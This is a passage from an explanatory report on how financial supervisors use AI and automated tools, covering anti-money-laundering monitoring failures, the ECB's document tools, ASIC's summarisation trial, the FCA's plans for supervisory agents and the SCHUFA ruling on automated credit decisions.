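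Automation bias does not explain most of this well, but misplaced trust played a part at TD. Later reviews wrongly listed ACH payments as covered, which could have misled anyone who relied on them. FinCEN found no evidence that staff told the bank's directors about the monitoring gaps until late in the period, so the directors may have believed that the software worked. They did, however, know about staff shortages and long backlogs of alerts. Commonwealth Bank's record is also mixed, because it left some accounts poorly monitored for 16 months after finding the cause.

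The banks needed different safeguards. A test deposit with code 5000 would have exposed Commonwealth Bank's reporting fault in days, and a test name would have exposed the fault at Starling. At TD, managers already knew most of what a test would have shown. TD needed someone independent of the compliance budget who could see the results and make the bank pay for repairs.

A supervisor could catch some of these failures by requiring banks to report each month, for each type of payment, how many payments they processed, how many they monitored and how many alerts they raised. Starling's zero alerts would have stood out, and so would TD's missing ACH payments. TD could have sent wrong figures, as it did in its own coverage reviews, but a false report to a supervisor is easier to punish than a vague description of a monitoring scenario. This check might have missed Commonwealth Bank's missing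 code, because the bank did monitor its deposit machines for suspicious activity and failed only to file the separate reports on large cash transactions.

### When a supervisor distrusts a system too much

By contrast, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), objected to the way the online bank bunq used AI and data analysis to learn about its customers. Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and nature of their relationship with each customer, which means knowing roughly what the customer wants the account for. DutchNews.nl's *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) reports that on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that DNB had been wrong to forbid bunq's approach.

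The tribunal held that DNB had not shown that bunq's method broke the law, according to Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* (2022). The law firm Allen & Overy, in *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, read the ruling as letting banks fit their checks to their business. The ruling did not establish that bunq's method caught more criminals than an ordinary questionnaire.

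bunq (2022) told its customers that it had won a historic case, but the victory was partial. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) pointed out that the tribunal had upheld several other breaches. bunq had failed to investigate where a customer's money came from, to establish who ultimately owned a business customer, and to follow the rules on people with prominent political positions.

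DNB reasonably wanted good information about what customers planned to do. Much of FinCEN's evidence against TD rests on the contrast between what customers told the bank and what they did. One supposed heating and air-conditioning company told TD that its annual sales were at most $500,000, then moved more than $3.5 million through its account in nine months. But TD had that information and did not use it. A questionnaire helps only if somebody compares the answers with the payments. A bank that analyses its data well might also notice the mismatch by comparing the company with similar businesses.

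Too much distrust of new methods also does harm. The dispute, which DNB traces to a letter of February 2019, took more than three years to reach the tribunal's ruling. That gave other banks a reason to stay with methods the supervisor already knew, which are not necessarily safer. TD's software, for example, used fixed rules, and its first scenarios came ready-made from the supplier. Such distrust is algorithm aversion at the level of an institution, where a supervisor may demand proof of a new method that it never demanded of the old one. DNB has since shown more openness. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications service, DNB wants to give banks more room to use machine learning to rate customers' risk and monitor their transactions.

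After the ruling, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 for serious deficiencies in the bank's money-laundering controls between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). bunq objected within days, and DNB decided on the objection that October. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Bunq fined €2.6m in the Netherlands for monitoring breaches* reports that the fine rested on only four customer files. Four files can't show how often bunq's monitoring failed, but they let DNB point to particular customers whom the bank had not monitored properly, which is stronger ground than a general objection to its method.

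## AI tools that read documents for supervisors

DNB's fine against bunq was based on four customer files, few enough for staff to read line by line. But large authorities hold millions of pages of inspection documents, applications and letters, and have begun to use AI to search, translate and summarise them. Staff still make the decisions, but the tools affect which facts they know when they decide. These tools respond to a supervisor's request, though some newer systems can flag cases without one.

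### The European Central Bank's tools

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 large banking groups, working with national authorities. Supervisory Board member Machado's speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (2025) and Hoppe's newsletter article *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (2025) describe the ECB's main tools.

| Tool | What it does |
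|---|---|
| Athena | Searches, translates and summarises documents, and answers questions about them |
| Heimdall | Translates questionnaires about proposed bank directors and flags possible problems |
| Medusa | Searches supervisors' past findings and the measures they imposed |
| Delphi | Combines market indicators with news about banks |
| Navi | Draws networks of ownership and funding |
| OSICredit | Helps inspectors choose which loan files to examine, partly by machine learning |

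Around 2024, Elizabeth McCaul of the ECB said its 14 applications and platforms had more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national supervisors, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. That figure covers all the tools, so it doesn't show how many people relied on Athena or how often.

Athena is most useful during an inspection, when a bank sends in many documents, often in its own language. Athena translates them into English. The inspectors choose the most important documents and enter a list of questions, and Athena answers each one and cites the passages it used. In 2025 the ECB upgraded Athena with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

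Supervisors use Heimdall for the ECB's most common type of decision, which is whether a person is suitable to be a bank director. These assessments made up 48.8% of the 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025, or about 1,240. Heimdall translates the candidate's questionnaire and flags possible problems, and then staff assess the candidate. The average assessment took 97 days in 2024, down from 109 in 2023, and Hoppe attributes part of the drop to Heimdall.

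Hoppe also credits Heimdall with making decisions more consistent. But if the tool misses a certain kind of evasive answer, it will miss it at every bank, whereas an examiner with the same weakness would miss it only in their own files. Neither Hoppe nor Machado gives a figure for the problems that Heimdall fails to flag.

Machado insisted that the tools do not replace human judgement, and acknowledged the risk that staff will routinely accept AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. The ECB tries to reduce this risk through training, a culture of mutual challenge and links to the evidence behind each output. The links help inspectors who can read the original, but an inspector who reads only English would need another translation to check a document in Finnish.

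### How many authorities use them

Most surveys count all kinds of suptech, much of which does not read documents. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* found that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions used suptech in 2025. About 95% of those 21 had tools for collecting and validating data, and AI was much less common.

The broadest figures come from the annual State of SupTech Report by the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university research group, and a partner company. Citing the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum (2025) reports that 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one suptech tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022. Some of that growth may only reflect the survey reaching more authorities. Lehtmets (2025), a consultant to supervisors, writes in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter* that the 2025 edition drew on 312 authorities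 over four years, of which 148 took part in 2025.

*AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a think tank at the World Bank, cites the State of SupTech Report for the finding that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use suptech of some kind, compared with 53% in emerging and developing economies. The brief's summary gives the same percentages for AI-powered suptech, which is less plausible because only 30% of the 120 emerging-economy authorities surveyed were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis.

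Even figures specifically about AI can mislead. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) found that 60% of authorities were exploring or piloting AI, but more than half of those were only doing initial research. The share using generative AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 19% in 2024.

In *Making suptech work*, Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025) used the 2024 survey's data on 112 authorities in 97 countries to study what predicts deployment. They looked separately at whether an authority had any tools at a given stage of development and how many it had. An authority's size and mandate helped to predict whether it had started advanced projects. Having a dedicated suptech unit was the most important predictor of how many tools it had in use. Authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech used about 20 more tools than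 authorities without them.

These are correlations, and an authority already keen on technology is more likely to set up a unit and write strategies. The study also counts a tool that staff ignore the same as one they use every day. Another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *High expectation but low integration*, recommends judging the integration of supervisors' information systems mainly by how effective supervision has become. Effectiveness is much harder to measure, since nobody can easily count the bank failures a tool prevented.

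### Why so few authorities name bias as a barrier

Resch argues in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion piece for American Banker, that authorities are neglecting the ethics of their own AI. The evidence again comes from the 2025 State of SupTech survey, in which only 8.8% of authorities named ethical concerns or unintended social effects as a barrier to deployment, and 8.1% named algorithmic bias or discrimination. If all 148 participants answered the question, those percentages represent 13 and 12 authorities.

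The survey covered barriers to deployment, so it does not establish the premise of Resch's question, that few authorities see bias as "a challenge worth solving". An authority might not report bias as a barrier because it had already dealt with it or because it had never thought about it. By comparison, 64% reported fragmented or inconsistent data and 18% named the difficulty of explaining AI outputs, which are problems that staff run into as soon as they try to build something.

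There is better evidence for Resch's suggestion that authorities miss bias because they rarely look for it. In the same survey, 37% of respondents had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and only 6% carried out regular ethical audits. Bias in a document tool could be hard to notice. For example, if Athena summarised documents in Maltese less completely than documents in German, inspectors might conclude that Maltese banks had fewer problems.

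### The Australian trial

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether AI could summarise documents as well as its staff. According to RNZ (2024), ASIC told reporters that reading every submission to parliamentary inquiries was becoming too much work. Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC from 15 January to 16 February.

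The documents were five submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces an account of the design. After comparing several models, the team chose Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta. They prompted it to summarise each submission, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, and to give page references. Ten members of staff did the same task.

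Five ASIC employees then marked the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged each summary on its coherence, its length and how well it identified what ASIC had asked for. Staff scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The model did worse on every criterion. Three of the five markers said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, which may have affected their marks.

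The markers' comments are more useful than the scores. interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes many of these comments. One summary left out much of what a submission said about ASIC, although that material appeared under the heading "corporate regulator". Another opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement. In one case the model added analysis that was not in the document, while the human summary just noted that the document didn't mention ASIC. The markers generally agreed that the model could create more work, because staff would have to check its facts or go back to the original document.

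ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". However, Amazon's draft report said that some summaries contained misleading information. False statements in a summary are harder to notice than bland writing because readers usually need the original document to spot them.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 is long out of date, the team spent only a week improving the model and its prompts, and five documents are too few to estimate how often the model made each kind of mistake. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that ASIC shelved the tool straight after the pilot, but CGAP reports that ASIC uses other AI tools to find illegal and misleading financial promotions online.

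The journalist at interest.co.nz also asked a newer model, Llama 3.1, to summarise the article about the trial. Llama 3.1 got most things right but described Llama 2 as Amazon's model. A single test is weak evidence, but it illustrates how errors change as models improve. One wrong name in a fluent, otherwise accurate paragraph may well be harder to notice than the faults markers saw in a summary that was "wordy and pointless".

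The trial also did not test over-reliance. It compared the model's summaries with summaries written by people, but an authority needs to know whether supervisors who use the summaries reach worse conclusions than those who read the documents. This could happen even with a better model, because supervisors are likely to check a good tool less.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can contain a false statement or omit an important one. Athena's source references let an inspector check a statement against the original passage, but they don't help with omissions, because a passage that the summary leaves out has no reference. ASIC's markers could spot the missing material by comparing the summaries with the submissions, which is the work that the tool was supposed to save.

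Suppose a bank's file takes eight hours to read and its summary takes ten minutes. Checking every reference in the summary against the file might take another hour, and would reveal most of the false statements. To be sure that the summary omits nothing important, the supervisor would have to read the whole file, so the tool saves time only if staff leave most of the file unread.

Staff summaries have the same weakness, and in the ASIC trial they lost almost a fifth of the available marks. But a supervisor can ask a colleague what they left out and why, and learns over time what that colleague tends to miss. A supervisor can also ask a model follow-up questions, but has to think of them first. An examiner would already have had to spot the problem at JPMorgan, for example, to ask why its measured risk had halved.

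An authority can check for omissions more cheaply than an individual supervisor can. It doesn't need to verify every summary if it regularly picks some documents at random and has someone read them in full before seeing what the tool produced. If the tool omits something important in a share *p* of documents, and the people checking never miss an omission, the chance of finding at least one in *n* documents is

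1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Sampling documents is a good way to detect a mediocre tool, but finding the rare failures of a good one takes much more reading. If the tool fails on 5% of documents, reading 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding a failure, and reading 59 gives a 95% chance. For Heimdall, 59 questionnaires would be less than 5% of a year's decisions. If the tool fails on only 1%, the authority would need to read 299 documents, almost a quarter of a year's decisions, for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

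OSICredit can use machine learning to suggest loan files of particular interest, which is a sensible use of inspectors' limited time. But inspectors who read only the suggested files will not learn what the others contain, so they also need to read a random sample.

Banks could also learn to tailor their documents to the tools. Machado warned of "AI talking to AI", in which banks use AI to draft documents, supervisors use AI to review them, and the real risks remain hidden. The ECB's countermeasures are to sample raw data, compare what banks write with independent indicators, and question anything that looks too neat. The incentive resembles the one Barr feared after the Fed published its stress-test models. A bank could run its draft through a similar AI model and rewrite it until the summary left out an awkward fact. The fact would still be in the document, so the bank could say it had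 disclosed it.

### Evidence that nobody has read

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that, without the tools, the documents often go unread. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has argued that authorities may already hold decisive evidence that they have not read. If so, failing to use the data is a failure of supervision. Banks spend money to produce the reports, and a bank that hears nothing back may reasonably assume that its supervisor has no objection.

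An AI tool that misses some problems can still help with documents that staff would never have opened. If it finds half of the serious problems in them, supervisors learn about half instead of none. The benefit disappears if supervisors then treat the documents as reviewed and cancel an inspection that would have found the rest. For documents that staff used to read carefully, the same tool could make supervision worse.

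The failures at the banks in earlier sections only partly support Bailey. AUSTRAC could perhaps have found Commonwealth Bank's missing code sooner in reports it already held, but that needed an ordinary database query rather than a language model. Simple software could also have flagged the gaps in JPMorgan's reports to the OCC.

JPMorgan had told the OCC about its new risk model, and the FCA knew that Starling's sanctions screening was narrow. An accurate summary would only have repeated these facts to supervisors. A tool might have helped more by connecting one of them to other information on file, such as data on JPMorgan's positions, but only if it had access to both.

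Many authorities could not give it that access. *High expectation but low integration* found that almost half of the authorities surveyed still had fragmented information systems. The ECB has built a shared data store called Agora so that supervisors can combine data without copying it between systems. Connecting data in this way may uncover more neglected evidence than better summaries would.

### Whether supervisors check the output

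The published accounts describe safeguards in much more detail than results. Machado said that every AI use case at the ECB, including prototypes, must go through an internal assessment of operational risk. According to Resch, the FCA requires an independent evaluation of each use case before deployment. Neither account covers how often staff open the cited sources, how many errors they find, or how often they reach a different conclusion from the one a summary suggested.

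CGAP reports that most emerging-economy authorities in the State of SupTech survey found that suptech had streamlined their work, and 62% said it had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks. These answers are the authorities' own judgements and cover all suptech, not only tools that read documents. An authority that never looks for its tools' omissions will not consider them when judging the tools. Supervisors' belief that they check the sources is also weak evidence, given the false memories of some pilots in Mosier, Skitka and Heers's experiment.

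Formal checking also appears to be rare. In the 2025 survey, only 5% of authorities published transparency reports on how AI affected their supervisory decisions, and 12% required developers and users to have training in ethical AI. An authority without a transparency report may still check its tools carefully, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Software can record whether a supervisor opened a source before relying on an answer, though not whether they read it. An authority could publish how often this happens, alongside the number of errors staff reported. Very few reported errors would be reassuring only if a random sample of documents read in full also contained few.

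A better test would use old files in which the authority has since identified the problem. The authority could give one group of supervisors the full documents and another the AI tool, allow both the same amount of time, and count how many in each group found the problem. The cases should never have become public, because a language model may have been trained on news reports of how a famous failure ended.

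## The UK regulator's plan to supervise with AI agents

The FCA is developing AI agents that would continuously monitor firms' data and select which cases reach its staff, whereas the ECB's document tools mostly respond to supervisors' queries. A supervisor who gets a poor summary still knows the document exists and can open it, but if an agent wrongly fails to flag a firm, FCA staff may not consider that firm at all.

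### What the FCA has announced

The plan took shape during 2026. In June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, where banks, funds and brokers trade with one another. In July the Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board, recommended an "agentic supervisory model". In October Jessica Rusu, who is in charge of the FCA's data and intelligence, gave a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), in which, according to National Law Review (2026), she announced that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to combine intelligence from many sources and detect early warning signs. Law360's *FCA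 Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* adds that the FCA wants to automate more of its supervisory work and intervene more quickly.

By October the plan for the first responder was more specific. It would supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes it as still in development, along with tools to oversee about 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under the FCA's money-laundering supervision. Days after Rusu's speech, Rathi suggested in a draft speech that agents could also review whole cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point out gaps to staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* summarises the FCA's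 work programme for 2026/27, which includes more modest tools.

| Project | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine-readable access to the FCA's rulebook | In use since August |
| First responder for about 9,000 small firms | In development |
| Tools for about 60,000 legal and accounting firms | In development |
| Generative AI to review documents, and a tool to speed up authorisations | Planned for 2026/27 |
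| Agents that review whole cases | Under consideration, with no timetable |

The rulebook is the only finished project in the table, and it helps firms' software read the rules but does not supervise firms. The FCA expects to phase in the 60,000 firms between late 2028 and 2030, but the transfer needs legislation and the number may change.

The figure of a billion rows of data a day in Rathi's June speech covers the FCA's data sets in general, and the first responder may use only some of them.

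### How a case would move through the system

Mills describes five levels of AI autonomy, defined by the person's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant level, AI recommends and the person decides. At the approver level, AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the observer level, AI acts within agreed limits while the person monitors the results. Mills recommends that the FCA develop its own AI as far as the consultant and approver levels, but not the observer level, which would keep a human "in the loop" to decide or authorise rather than "on the loop" to monitor.

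Suppose a small broker's client buys shares in a company two days before a takeover bid. The broker sends the FCA a transaction report with the buyer's identity and the price, quantity and time of the trade. An agent could compare the purchase with the client's earlier trades, including those the broker cannot see because they went through other brokers.

The agent's possible next steps depend on details that the FCA has not settled publicly. Under Mills's model, agents could sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the FCA's expectations, keep a log of issues and draft requests for information for a supervisor to approve. Mills would also let the FCA automate routine, lower-risk processes. Human supervisors would handle contact with firms, except for communication between agents, so an FCA agent might question a broker's agent with no person involved on either side.

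If the answers looked bad, people would decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action. In Rathi's October draft, human specialists also make the judgements about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system.

However, human approval covers only the cases the agent flags. If the agent classifies the share purchase as normal, no draft reaches a supervisor, so nobody approves the decision to do nothing. For the firms it passes over, the agent in effect works at the observer level, even if the FCA has formally limited it to the approver level.

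The broker has little to contest until the FCA acts. Mondaq's *Beyond The Headlines* (2026) describes the process in ordinary cases. The FCA often invites a firm to accept restrictions voluntarily. If the firm refuses, the FCA can impose them, and the firm can challenge them only in the Upper Tribunal, usually in public. Before 2021 the FCA needed approval from its Regulatory Decisions Committee, where the firm could argue its case in private.

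This route lets a firm challenge a restriction but not the alert that led to it. Neither Mills's recommendation nor Rathi's June speech covers whether the FCA will tell a firm that an agent selected it, or let the firm see and correct the agent's reasoning. A small broker that gets a request for information will probably answer it without challenging it, even if the agent misread a time stamp. Neither document gives error rates, alert thresholds or a plan for recording what the agents dismiss.

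Mills wants the FCA's own use of AI to meet the standards it expects of firms. Those standards include continuous monitoring and clearly defined triggers for passing a case to a person, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA has also told firms to put governance in place before deployment rather than add it afterwards. It could apply that advice to the first responder by publishing the missing details before deploying it.

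### The case for using agents

Checking a billion rows of data a day would take almost 35,000 people, each checking one row a second for eight hours. Ordinary surveillance software can already search data on this scale. An agent could also do some of an analyst's work after an alert, such as looking up the client's history, checking the news and drafting a question to the firm.

The FCA will supervise the 60,000 legal and accounting firms in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. It cannot examine many of these firms closely each year, so without an agent, most small firms would realistically get very little attention.

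Some risks are visible only to someone who can see many firms at once. Mills gives the example of a widely used AI model that changes its behaviour after an update. If 30 lenders buy the same credit model and the update makes it score self-employed borrowers slightly too low, each lender may see a small rise in refusals and ignore it. The FCA could see the rise at all 30 lenders in the same week.

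Speed matters because criminals and traders also use AI. Mills called this "an arms race" in a newspaper interview, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Rusu told a parliamentary committee that financial crime costs the United Kingdom about £15 billion a year, which Legal 500 reports as a reason for the FCA to invest in its own AI. That figure doesn't indicate how much financial crime the agents would prevent.

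The FCA hopes that agents will free supervisors for more complex work, but Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here. New supervisors learn what normal trading looks like from routine cases, and they will need that knowledge to judge the difficult cases that the agents pass to them. Mills recommends training and new working methods for the FCA's staff, but training is a weak substitute for handling a few hundred ordinary cases.

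### Mills's warning about thresholds

Mills cautions that closer monitoring could discourage innovation, competition and reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA calibrates its tolerances, its thresholds for what counts as material, and its appetite for risk.

The problem arises because supervisors currently miss many small breaches, so they never have to decide what to do about them. If an agent detected every late report, the FCA would have to choose which ones to ignore. If the first responder raised an alert for one row in a million, a billion rows a day would produce 1,000 daily alerts. If staff turned each alert into a letter, small firms would spend much of their time replying, and some might avoid unusual but legitimate trades.

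The rules also allow exceptions. The FCA is simplifying its transaction reports from April 2028, and since August 2026 it has let firms adopt several of the changes early without facing enforcement action, according to Mondaq's *FCA* (2026). An agent that applied only the old rules would flag firms for early changes that the FCA had permitted.

Mills warned about the harm from too many alerts. A higher threshold would reduce that harm, but the agent would then miss more problems. TD Bank's managers handled this trade-off badly, largely to keep costs down. The FCA could also face more pressure to avoid unnecessary alerts than to avoid missed ones. It has a legal objective to support economic growth and competitiveness, and a firm that gets an unnecessary letter can complain, while the future victims of a firm the agent missed don't know they have anything to complain about.

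The FCA therefore needs to estimate what the agent would miss at each threshold. Without that estimate, staff would see the extra alerts from a low threshold every morning, but would rarely find out what a high threshold had missed.

### Where AI suits a financial authority

Six criteria from *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (2023), by the financial economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, can help distinguish the FCA's better uses of AI from its worse ones. An authority should ask whether the AI has enough data to learn from, whether the rules stay fixed and whether the aims are clear. It should also ask who has the authority to decide, whether someone can answer for mistakes, and how much damage a mistake would do.

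AI does well by these criteria on routine work with plenty of examples, such as detecting common kinds of fraud. It does badly in a financial crisis, partly because there is little data to learn from. A rich country may go decades between crises, and each one differs from the last. The authorities' aims also change as a crisis unfolds. A government that has promised never to rescue banks may decide over a weekend that it must, and a machine could not have predicted this from the government's earlier statements of its aims. OFHEO's stress test had a simpler version of the data problem, because the data behind its model included no nationwide fall in house prices.

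The table applies three of the criteria to the FCA's possible uses.

| Use | Data | Aim | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that transaction reports are complete | Plentiful | Clear | Usually small |
| Spotting market abuse | Many trades, but few proven cases | Fairly clear, but often depends on what a trader knew | An abuser escapes, or an honest firm faces an inquiry |
| Choosing which legal and accounting firms to examine | Little history at the FCA | Less clear, because successful laundering stays hidden | A firm may help launderers for years |
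| Judging whether a shock will become a crisis | Very few past cases | Changes during the crisis | Possibly catastrophic |

The first responder could be checking transaction reports or looking for market abuse. Rathi linked it to market abuse in June, while the October accounts describe it as supervising firms that report transactions. Machines are well suited to checking the reports. Spotting abuse is harder because a lucky trade and an illegal one can look identical in the data, but an agent can still help narrow the search.

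Even the easy task will not have fixed rules for a while, because the new reporting regime cuts the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 and removes about seven million financial instruments from its scope. An agent that treats missing fields as suspicious, or has learned to rely on a field that has been removed, will need careful retesting in April 2028. Commonwealth Bank's failure to report large deposits began with a smaller data change.

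The tools for legal and accounting firms fit the criteria less well. Professional bodies and the tax authority supervise most of these firms now, so the FCA will depend on records that other organisations kept in different ways. Mills also expects smaller firms to need more time to supply structured data, and many law and accounting practices are small.

Agents that look for patterns across the market could help before a crisis, for example by detecting that 30 lenders' models changed in the same week. Judging whether the change is dangerous is a different task, and Rathi's plan to leave it to specialists fits the argument well. But the specialists might take a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong.

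AI has become far more capable since 2023, and current models can reason about situations with few precedents. This weakens the objection about scarce data but has little effect on the objection about aims, because better reasoning cannot settle how much public money a government should risk to save a bank.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expected AI to spread unnoticed through authorities and take on higher-level work because it is cheap and performs well. Even if the FCA follows Mills's advice to stop at the approver level, its agents could operate at the observer level in practice, because supervisors may approve almost everything the agents draft.

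### Why triage is hard to audit

An agent that does triage sorts cases by how urgently they need attention. FCA staff examine the firms it flags and find out whether it was right, but they seldom examine the others, so its mistakes about those firms stay hidden.

Suppose an agent flags 450 of the 9,000 small firms, and inspectors find serious problems at 120 of the flagged firms. The table shows two hypothetical agents with this record.

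| | Good agent | Poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Flagged firms with serious problems | 120 | 120 |
| Other firms with serious problems | 60 | 480 |
| Share of problem firms flagged | 67% | 20% |

The FCA would see only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. A manager could correctly report that more than a quarter of the agent's flags led the FCA to a serious problem, but would not know whether the agent had missed 60 firms or 480.

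Retraining can make this worse. If the FCA trains the next version on inspection results, the firms that nobody inspected either drop out of the data or count as clean. An agent that began by overlooking a certain kind of firm would then learn to treat such firms as safe. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the answer is known only for the cases that were selected earlier.

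### Random inspection

The FCA could measure what the agent misses by inspecting some of the other 8,550 firms at random. In 200 inspections, staff would expect to find one or two problem firms if the agent were good, and about 11 if it were poor. Similarly, the US tax authority audits a random sample of tax returns because auditing only suspicious ones cannot show how much tax people underpay overall.

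The estimate is simple. If staff inspect *n* of the *N* unflagged firms and find *k* with serious problems, the agent has missed about

*N* × *k* / *n*

firms. Three finds in 200 inspections would suggest about 128 missed firms, although the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 30 to 370. A year's sample can therefore expose a very poor agent but cannot measure a decent one precisely. Five years at the same rate would narrow the range to about 70 to 210, provided that the agent and the firms had not changed much in the meantime.

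Random inspections cost a lot for each serious problem they find. With the good agent, about one in four flagged firms has a serious problem, compared with about one in 140 unflagged firms. A manager under pressure to produce results will want to cut the random visits first. These visits also burden honest firms. The FCA could reduce both the expense and the burden by starting each inspection with a review of the firm's records, and by sampling more heavily among firms just below the alert threshold. It would then have to adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling and still give every firm some chance of selection.

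Inspectors should not know which firms the agent flagged. An inspector who knows that a firm came from the random sample may expect to find nothing and look less hard, which would make the agent seem better than it is. Even a careful inspector will miss well-hidden abuse, so the inspections give only a minimum estimate of how much there is.

An easier check uses cases that the FCA learns about in other ways. Brokers and trading venues must already report suspicious trades to the FCA, and whistleblowers report others. The FCA could count how many of these cases the agent had flagged beforehand. This would reveal little about abuse that nobody notices, so it could supplement random inspection but not replace it.

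Mills's recommendation does not include random inspections. The arrival of the legal and accounting firms would be a good time to begin them, because the FCA's agents will not yet have influenced which of those firms have been inspected. If staff inspected 600 of the 60,000 firms at random and found serious problems at 30, the share of all 60,000 with serious problems would probably be between 3% and 7%. The FCA could then judge its agents against that estimate from the start.

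## The SCHUFA ruling and European law on human review

A small broker has little chance to contest an FCA agent's decision to select it for questioning. People refused a loan in the European Union because of a computer's score have stronger rights, which the EU's highest court extended in December 2023. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for the companies that build and use such systems.

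### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It scores a person by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as the group did. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA.

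OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the law.

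Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

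If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's account, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and lenders generally do not know how the score is produced. The Court saw this as a way around Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

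The ruling, which did not ban credit scores, left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

### What a signature is worth

Since the ruling, having an employee approve every refusal gives a lender little protection from Article 22 if the employee merely follows the score, because the score already counts as a decision before the employee sees it. Green warned in 2022 that rules against "solely" automated decisions, which accounted for 20 of the 41 policies in the survey, encourage this kind of rubber-stamping.

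The ruling is clearest where one company produces the score and another uses it. OQ's case did not involve a bank that scores its own customers, and such a bank could explain its own scores. However, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the ruling more broadly, so that Article 22 applies whenever an automated result decisively shapes the final decision, even if the person responsible has real power to depart from that result.

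The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Another court might find that a particular lender gives scores less weight.

How often staff agree with the score can mislead a court about whether they review cases themselves. Suppose two loan officers each follow the score in 98 cases out of 100. One reads the file and reaches a view before looking at the score, while the other just clicks "approve". To tell them apart, a court would also need to know how long they spent on each file and what they looked at first.

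According to Green, some official guidance treats very frequent agreement between staff and a system as a sign that a decision is really automated. A lender that took this too literally could have staff override results just to make the process look less automated, which could add errors. In the earlier example of a model that gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong, overriding 5% of its results at random would correct two or three errors and add 47 or 48, almost doubling the number of wrong results.

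### The right to an explanation

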